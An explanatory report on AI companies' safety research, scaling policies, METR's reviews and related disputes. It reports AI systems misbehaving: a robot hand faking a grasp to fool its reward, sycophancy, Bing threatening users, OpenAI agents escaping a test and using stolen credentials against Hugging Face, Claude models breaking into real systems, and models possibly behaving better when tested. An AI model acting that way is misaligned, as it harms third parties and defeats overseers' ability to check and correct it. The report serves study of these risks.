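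Human feedback made up 39% of the papers and interpretability another 24%. The zeros at the bottom are a little misleading. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interactions between AI systems, and it had published simulations for testing whether AI agents cooperate, but the search missed this work, partly because the titles lacked the right keywords. Totals this small depend heavily on how the search is done. A coding error had also caused the first version of the study to omit some relevant papers.

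The companies also leave some research unpublished. A paper on defending a model against attack may help attackers, and a method that makes a model both safer and more capable may be too valuable to share with competitors. Some researchers don't get round to writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues therefore also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research, regardless of how much the company had published.

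### What a company gains

AI companies may have three incentives to take up safety research. It may improve a company's reputation, which attracts customers and staff, and help it avoid embarrassments such as the one in 2023, when Microsoft's newly launched Bing chatbot threatened some users. It may help the company comply with regulation, such as a law that requires it to explain how an AI system reached a decision. Or it may make the product more useful.

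Training chatbots with human feedback makes them less offensive, less likely to give criminal advice and much more helpful. Robustness research also has commercial value, because customers won't buy a surgical robot or a driverless car that fails in unusual conditions.

Companies have much less to gain from research on multi-agent safety. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between trading programs helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the value of shares, although nobody had designed any of the programs to do that. If AI systems from several companies caused something similar, it would be hard to tell which company was to blame, so each has only a weak reason to study the danger.

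Research on model organisms could even hurt a company. Building a deceptive model to study it may alarm the public and give regulators evidence for stricter rules. If an accident happens later, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent because its own researchers knew of the danger. Such research can therefore go undone even if nobody decides to block it.

Safety by design has a different problem, which is that adopting it might require developers to give up the methods behind every leading model, much as redesigning a whole farm requires more of a farmer than switching to a permitted spray. Developers today mostly test finished models for dangerous behaviour and take some reassurance from not finding it. Safety-by-design researchers want to build systems with firmer guarantees, in some cases mathematical proofs. The work could take many years, and the first results might be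 less capable than existing systems. Even MIRI, which had long championed one version, had moved away from it by 2024 because it no longer expected results in time. The British government has put £59 million into another version.

Delaney and colleagues left the values of founders and employees out of their analysis because it was unclear which research those values would favour, and because profit might matter more as the stakes rose. This was a sensible simplification, but it leaves them without a good explanation for why companies do interpretability research, which customers hardly notice and which has only indirect commercial benefits. Anthropic wrote most of the 19 papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may be the reason.

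### How well did the predictions do?

They expected the companies to remain fairly uninterested in model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning would grow somewhat, and they saw little reason for the four largest categories to shrink.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for the same companies. The closest study is *Whose Safety?*, which covers 2,182 safety papers that ten AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. It doesn't separate company papers from university ones, and it misses the many papers that Anthropic and OpenAI publish only on their own websites. Across the whole field, the popular subjects remained popular. Interpretability accounted for 35% of the papers, attacks on models to find their weaknesses for 19%, and training models to behave as intended for 18%. Only 19 papers were about multi-agent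 safety, three about model organisms and two about control.

These figures fit the predictions about multi-agent safety and the largest categories. They may be misleading about model organisms, because Anthropic has continued to publish this work. In March 2025, for example, its researchers described training a model to have a hidden objective so that other teams could practise discovering it. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic pioneered the field and might continue the work despite the usual incentives.

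Companies also now seem to take control and honesty more seriously than the conference papers suggest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gathers evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which a panel of experts grades. The index describes Google DeepMind's research plan of April 2025, which relies partly on security measures that should work even if a model has the wrong goals. It also reports that the documents OpenAI publishes with new models now include research on whether the models' written reasoning can be monitored, and it credits Anthropic with solid tests for scheming.

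Predictions based on the companies' incentives were therefore fairly accurate. But a prediction of "somewhat more" is easy to satisfy, especially when the starting point is zero papers. The evidence for control also comes mainly from plans and tests, and a company can announce a plan without doing much research.

### Problems that appear after release

All of Delaney and colleagues' categories concern how to develop a safe model. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a broader definition that included problems with products people already use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. They used keywords and then a language model to classify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability.

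By this measure, safety made up 16% of companies' published research and 12% of universities'. But company researchers increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them. They did most of this work before release. Strauss and colleagues estimated, again using language models, that only 15% to 35% of the papers on testing dealt in any depth with AI systems in use. They also found hardly any company research on the safety of AI agents, which fits the prediction about multi-agent safety.

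Company work on bias had declined, leaving the subject almost entirely to universities. The companies that still discussed bias increasingly treated it as part of a model's personality, to be corrected in training. If a hospital used a chatbot to decide which patients to see first, a company might check whether the model expresses prejudiced opinions, while a statistician would want to know whether Black patients wait longer than other patients with the same symptoms. Both would be studying bias, but the company could finish its study without examining what happens to patients at the hospital.

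Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight high-stakes subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers contained any of these words, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. None of the papers covered the risk of people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

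A word search can miss papers that use different terms and catch papers that have nothing to do with danger. Only 26% of the papers on medicine and 18% of those on finance were about safety or reliability. The 4% therefore doesn't measure how much companies study the risks of these uses, and the true figure could well be lower.

Companies did fairly well on one of the eight subjects, accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors. They published about 24 papers on it and the universities 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Without accuracy, the companies' share falls to about 3% and the universities' to about 5%. We would expect this from the usefulness incentive, since paying customers will complain if a chatbot makes things up.

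The universities' share is also low, at 6%, partly because companies hold the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues point out that these records might reveal discrimination or manipulation that somebody could sue over, so the companies have good reason not to share them. Strauss's team wants accredited researchers to have access, with legal protection for everyone involved. Their project campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, so this conclusion suits them, but researchers do have difficulty getting these records.

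Lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because a researcher doesn't need a company's records to watch nurses use a chatbot. Safety researchers may also prefer experiments they can run quickly on a computer. *Whose Safety?* found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from deployed AI systems. Only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, but the study had put most papers on bias in a separate ethics category, which was bound to lower that figure.

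Strauss and colleagues blame this narrowness on both commercial pressure and the safety movement's older belief that the main danger lies in the model itself, which may one day act on its own. That belief gives the movement little reason to study how a bank uses today's chatbots. Similarly, growers had left wages out of the organic rules before large food companies arrived.

### Whose research gets noticed

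The topics that companies choose matter more because other researchers follow their work so closely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The true gap is probably larger, because the data left out an OpenAI paper on human feedback with about 13,000 citations. But a highly cited paper isn't necessarily good, and people may cite a company's paper simply because they use its product.

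Companies also pay for other people's research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) checked the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funding. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year covered. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

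None of this shows that the money changed what researchers found. Companies may choose to fund people whose work would have attracted attention anyway. The count is also a lower bound, because it includes only funding that authors acknowledged. Even researchers who might be expected to criticise the industry often have ties to it. Gnewuch and Ruas mention an earlier study in which 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company.

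*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that companies do carry out research with no obvious commercial use, but that it will always struggle to compete internally with projects that make money. That seems right, but governments and charities can support what companies neglect, and Delaney and colleagues undertook their count partly to help them do so. A company can help too, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it committed $7.5 million to an independent research fund that the UK AI Security Institute had created.

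If AI companies publish less, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a subject has disappeared from company papers because nobody there is working on it or because the results are now confidential. Strauss and colleagues found that published research on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suspect that DeepMind was withholding work for competitive reasons and had moved staff to its Gemini products. Publications also fell at Microsoft and at three of the universities studied, so secrecy probably isn't the only cause.

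### Human feedback, from a backflip to a chatbot

Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback because it is hard to write down exactly what people want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. That works well for chess, where winning is easy to define, but badly for tasks like tidying a room politely.

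In 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind tried scoring a simulated robot with people's judgments instead of a formula. The group included Dario Amodei, Shane Legg and Jan Leike, who were all worried about advanced AI. They showed people two short clips of the robot at a time and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A second program learned to predict the answers, and its predictions became the robot's score. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip, which would have been very hard to specify with a formula.

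The experiments also exposed a weakness in rewarding robots based on what people see. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

OpenAI then used the method on language models. Without further training, a language model continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in January 2022, contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained the model on the examples and then on the rankings. The contractors preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, even when the new model was less than a hundredth of the size. ChatGPT, which came out that November, used much the same method, and human feedback became a standard part of making a commercial chatbot.

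People still disagree about whether this was a success for safety. Delaney and colleagues agree that human feedback began as a safety technique, but say its largest benefit has been to make AI systems more helpful. The technique's harshest critics say safety researchers solved the problem that had kept language models from being a popular product, and so helped start the commercial race those researchers had feared.

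Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that researchers needed to try the simplest method before they could make progress on harder problems, and that companies would soon have found another way to make language models useful. He thought human feedback had probably made chatbots arrive a little sooner, but that what people learned outweighed this. Training with human feedback also improves safety directly, since it makes a chatbot less likely to abuse its users or help them commit crimes.

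Nobody can know how 2022 would have gone without human feedback, so the argument about timing may never be resolved. An easier question is how the original problem changed. The researchers of 2017 wanted machines to do what people really want, even when people would find it hard to judge the result. A company selling a chatbot mainly needs answers that customers like today. These aims overlap a good deal, but they differ when customers like a bad answer because they can't see what is wrong with it.

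Chatbots have a version of the robot hand's fault called sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Strauss and colleagues cite research showing that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that models trained on these preferences learn to give such answers. Anthropic's own researchers did some of this work, so the companies haven't ignored the problem. But if users enjoy flattery, a company has less reason to fix it than to fix a fault they dislike.

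Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour improvements to human feedback that they can use soon over more speculative work on supervising systems too capable for people to judge. Their figure of 39% covers both, so it doesn't measure how much effort goes into the more speculative work. Companies clearly took up human feedback, and it did what its inventors had hoped on tasks that people can judge. It is much less clear whether companies also took up the rest of the inventors' programme.

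### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability research has changed less as companies have taken it up. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and people can't tell by looking at them what the model has learned or why it gave a particular answer. Researchers hope to translate the numbers into concepts people understand, and eventually to find out whether a model is deceiving its developers.

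In 2024 Anthropic researchers identified patterns inside one of the company's models that corresponded to concepts such as deception, bias and unsafe computer code. Strengthening or weakening a pattern changed how the model behaved. For about a day Anthropic let the public talk to a version altered in this way, which brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to almost anything. The demonstration was good publicity, so interpretability research may do more for a company's reputation than Delaney and colleagues assumed. The researchers said only that the approach might plausibly improve safety.

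Since then the main companies have taken somewhat different directions. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was aiming for tools that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering a model. It would instead work on more practical problems and measure its progress by performance on simpler tasks that stand in for the real goal.

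DeepMind may have narrowed the question because it wanted quicker results. But its team gave scientific reasons, including its view that an incomplete understanding of a model had already proved useful, and a university group might have reached the same conclusion. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Even if the reasons were commercial, others can still pursue the broader question, because interpretability research doesn't require the largest models and suits universities well.

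Some of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute have a more basic objection, that "detection is not prevention". A tool that reveals a model's hidden goal doesn't remove it, and a company might release the model anyway.

### Safetywashing

Human feedback shows how hard it can be to separate safety from general improvement. A developer can describe a new model as safer because its answers are truer and more helpful, even if the improvement came entirely from making the model larger. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety, and they test how easily this could happen with the benchmarks (standard tests) that safety researchers use.

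They took 26 chatbot models and their scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They first rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model, and *PC₁* is the list of weights, then:

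capability scores = *B* × *PC₁*

This single number per model captured about 71% of the variation in all 12 tests. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by it, ranked them again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

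| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
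| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability. Scores on these benchmarks correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training, so a developer could raise its scores by spending more on training, without doing anything specifically for safety. The affected benchmarks included some for the kind of alignment that human feedback aims at. The researchers mention the argument that this kind of alignment is only "business alignment", because it fits models to people's preferences about tasks such as coding and editing. But they consider such intuitive arguments, for or against alignment research, unreliable without measurements.

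Small technical choices can determine whether a benchmark has this problem. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score adds the error in the model's confidence to a term that depends on how often the model is right. Suppose one model is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is about 0.05 (0.95 × 0.05) for the first model and 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) for the other, so the more accurate model appears far better calibrated. In language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of the confidence error alone had a correlation of only 20%.

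Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens, even without bad faith or a company's involvement. Companies want good publicity, researchers want grants for safety work, and people tend to assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes is about safety. In one of their examples, Google DeepMind reported high scores on part of a bias test as evidence of safety. The test's creators had included those questions only as a comparison, and scores on them mostly track a model's general ability.

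One objection is that comparing two safety techniques on the same model solves the problem, since the model's size can't then explain the difference. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but say that such conventions break down once a benchmark becomes popular. Another objection is that alignment remains important even if it currently improves with capability, because a more powerful system might keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues reply that, if so, existing benchmarks don't detect the danger. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't justify stopping the research.

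The argument in "Safetywashing" is weaker for research on supervising very capable systems. The paper judges this area partly by how well models score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. GPQA's creators made the questions difficult so that researchers could study how people might get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. The important result for that purpose is how well people do with the AI's help. A model's own GPQA score would be expected to correlate strongly with its general ability, so the correlation is little evidence of whether the research is useful.

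The correlations also can't establish causation. Companies that can afford to train very capable models can usually afford more safety work too, so a model might score well on both because its developer was rich. The 26 models date from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues stress that the results can change, and that some older robustness tests once measured something distinct from capability but no longer do.

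One recommendation is that safety researchers concentrate on problems that making models bigger won't solve. This is good advice for someone deciding what to work on, because companies will make models more capable anyway, but it is too narrow as a definition of safety. A driverless car that makes fewer mistakes is safer for its passengers, even if the improvement came from a more capable model and the manufacturer would have made that improvement for purely commercial reasons.

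## Do safety teams and safety policies constrain AI companies?

Safety research protects people only if somebody acts on the results, and for an AI company that can mean holding back a product it has spent heavily on. In 2023 a small non-profit called ARC Evals, now METR, suggested that each company list in advance the abilities it could not handle safely, test its models for them, and promise to stop making its models more capable if such an ability appeared before the protections were ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all since published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR still examines the companies' models.

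### A promise to stop

METR, then called ARC Evals, called its idea a "responsible scaling policy". *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed five things a good policy needs: limits on dangerous abilities, the protections required to contain them, tests that give early warning, a planned response, and a way for outsiders to check that the company keeps its commitments. The response had to include a pause if a model exceeded the limits and the company couldn't improve its protections quickly.

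In one example, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting this help and anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). If the developer couldn't prevent misuse, it would not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would stop building models with that ability until it could. For abilities that might lead to human extinction, ARC Evals thought a company might have to promise an indefinite pause.

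The proposal could attract both people who wanted an immediate halt to AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop when danger appeared and otherwise continue. Hess would probably call this dual-use design. But the agreement depended heavily on the tests, and ARC Evals warned that the science behind them was very new.

ARC Evals also allowed an exception for a company that had tried everything else to stop reckless rivals. Such a company might, in some circumstances, continue developing its own models, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that this was no longer safe. ARC Evals expected that voluntary promises would not be enough, and did not intend them to replace regulation.

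The proposal came partly from inside the industry. Paul Christiano, who contributed much of the thinking, had earlier led the human feedback work at OpenAI. Anthropic published its own policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its explanation, and thanked the group for its advice.

### Anthropic's policy in nine versions

Anthropic (2023) modelled its first policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each "AI Safety Level", or ASL, matched a degree of danger with a set of protections. Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2, and described ASL-3 in detail because it thought the next generation might reach it. It promised to pause if it became able to build stronger models before it could protect them. In a footnote, it rejected the argument that dangerous models were acceptable if other companies' models were already dangerous, because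 it thought this reasoning would encourage a race to the bottom.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026.

| Version | Date | Promise about pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause development or delay release whenever protections fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Don't train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections |
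| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The same |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, adding that Anthropic may choose to pause in others |
| 3.2 and 3.3 | April and May 2026 | No change |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | No change to the promise, but a revised definition of the models it covers |

The 2.x versions of the policy still required pauses, but gave Anthropic several ways to avoid one. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic could use temporary measures in place of full ASL-3 protections if they gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until it had ASL-3 security. By then, a new footnote had partly reversed the one from 2023. If a rival passed a danger threshold without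 equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the existing risk. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

Anthropic loosened some of its rules as they came closer to applying. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, but it dropped this promise in March 2025. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to trick a public model than to steal one. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made the change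 for this reason or because the old standard was hard to meet.

Anthropic has also published some of its lapses. In a review of its safety policy's first year, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other rounds, which could make a model look less capable than it was. It judged these lapses to have posed little danger. It also extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter deadline had led to rushed work.

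### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed staff to build better filters to block requests about chemical and biological weapons, and the ASL-3 protections had been affordable. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and this had mostly not happened.

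One reason was that nobody could say clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon, so Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

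Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the higher levels on its own. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that it was not yet possible to protect a model from the most capable government hackers. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it must match their protections before going ahead. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly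 doubled the pace of AI progress.

This leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It makes no promise about it because, it says, a pause might let the least careful companies set the pace. If that argument is right, a binding promise could do harm. But Anthropic has promised least about the situation in which the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

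In return, Anthropic accepted more scrutiny. It now publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the policy, must approve any decision to go ahead that Anthropic justifies partly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to demand an external review. Of the five parts of the ARC Evals proposal, Anthropic has strengthened the outside checks and weakened the planned response.

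People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about whether it broke a promise. The employee who led the policy's rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar promises. The employee also accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing even if its rivals did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy as depending on other companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders had concluded that every AI company's safety promises were worthless.

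Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it is hard to say that the company broke the policy's terms. But people make promises in advance because they expect to be tempted later, and a promise gives little protection if the company can rewrite it when it becomes difficult to keep.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, under which it would rate each model's danger as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, including hacking and weapons. It would sell only models rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing any that remained critical. OpenAI simplified the framework in April 2025. It can now release a model with high capability if the safeguards are good enough. If a model reaches the critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified the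 protections needed. It also removed mass persuasion from the dangers the framework covers.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. Under it, the company would pause development or release, or take other measures to control the danger, if a model reached a warning level before the protections were ready. Later versions also covered the risk that a model might manipulate people or resist human control.

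Both companies also allowed for exceptions based on what their rivals did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said that whether it followed its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. Two months later OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the decision publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

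Any one of these exceptions is defensible, and ARC Evals had suggested something similar. Together they are more worrying, because one careless company could give the other three a reason to relax. A voluntary policy can't solve this problem, but a government could by applying the same rule to every company.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

A company can also promise resources for safety research rather than limits on its own work. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would devote to the problem 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July.

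In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weak language model trained a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. The stronger model did better than the weaker one, but usually not as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

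OpenAI had not said how it would spread the promised computing power over the four years, so it could have argued that most was still to come. Closing the team after ten months made that argument hard to sustain. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI was buying chips so quickly that this amount would soon be a much smaller share of its total.

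Around the same time, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One safety researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had Altman's signature on them. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their agreements.

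The agreements would have kept outsiders from learning about broken promises like the one on computing power, whether or not Altman had read what he signed. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But employees can still lose their jobs for how they share information.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

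In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company told the Journal that the researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

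Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, gave their account in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the letter and the company's response. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

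OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It called the matter a breach of trust.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The researchers may have broken a rule while trying to make AI safer, and a company has good reason to protect information that could help rivals or attackers. As with Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, outsiders can't settle the question without documents that only the company can release. OpenAI could at least say which rule the researchers broke without revealing the information.

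The dismissals could weaken outside checks even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. An evaluator like METR learns a great deal from talking to staff, and staff who don't know why OpenAI dismissed their colleagues will probably say less. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's comments about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

### METR examines Anthropic's evidence

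METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considered whether the company's models might secretly work against it. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, arguing that its models probably weren't good at acting without being noticed, that severe hidden problems with their goals were unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably catch many of the harmful things they might try. It also listed ways it might be wrong, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed and behave better during them.

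METR's researchers examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. This reason weakens as the models improve.

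They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning it could not exclude the possibility that the models had harmful goals. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report made its monitoring look worse than the published evidence did.

For this review METR saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. The publication of such a critical review counts in Anthropic's favour. But outsiders can't learn much from a favourable review if the company could have blocked a critical one.

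Anthropic gave METR much more access for a second review, of AI that speeds up AI research. This time the company could remove only non-public information, and METR could say whether the removals affected its findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have passed the company's early warning threshold by then. The disagreement matters because the policy leaves the final judgement about a risk report to Anthropic's chief executive and another employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

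Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it can't be one. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts company employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these would usually have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom some governments place inside banks, though a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

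Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, though its reviews have been more critical than one would expect from a captured inspector. Its work has also helped uncover a break-in that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests and reported in July that it had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a fourth in records the search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

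Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on the available tests because it learned to pass them during training. Even an independent inspector with full access would face this difficulty.

### Safety findings that changed decisions

Despite these weaknesses, companies have changed course because of safety findings. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, citing a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could fix their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months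 ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Because of the restriction, Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales of its best kind of model. It may also have benefited, since news of a model too dangerous to release is good advertising. But a company that cared only about revenue could have advertised the model while selling it.

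The policy doesn't seem to have required this restraint. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed hacking as an ability to investigate but set no threshold for it, and version 3.4 leaves it out of the table of dangerous abilities. The best example of Anthropic holding back a model is therefore stronger evidence of its executives' good judgement at the time than of the policy's effectiveness, and the executives could decide differently in future.

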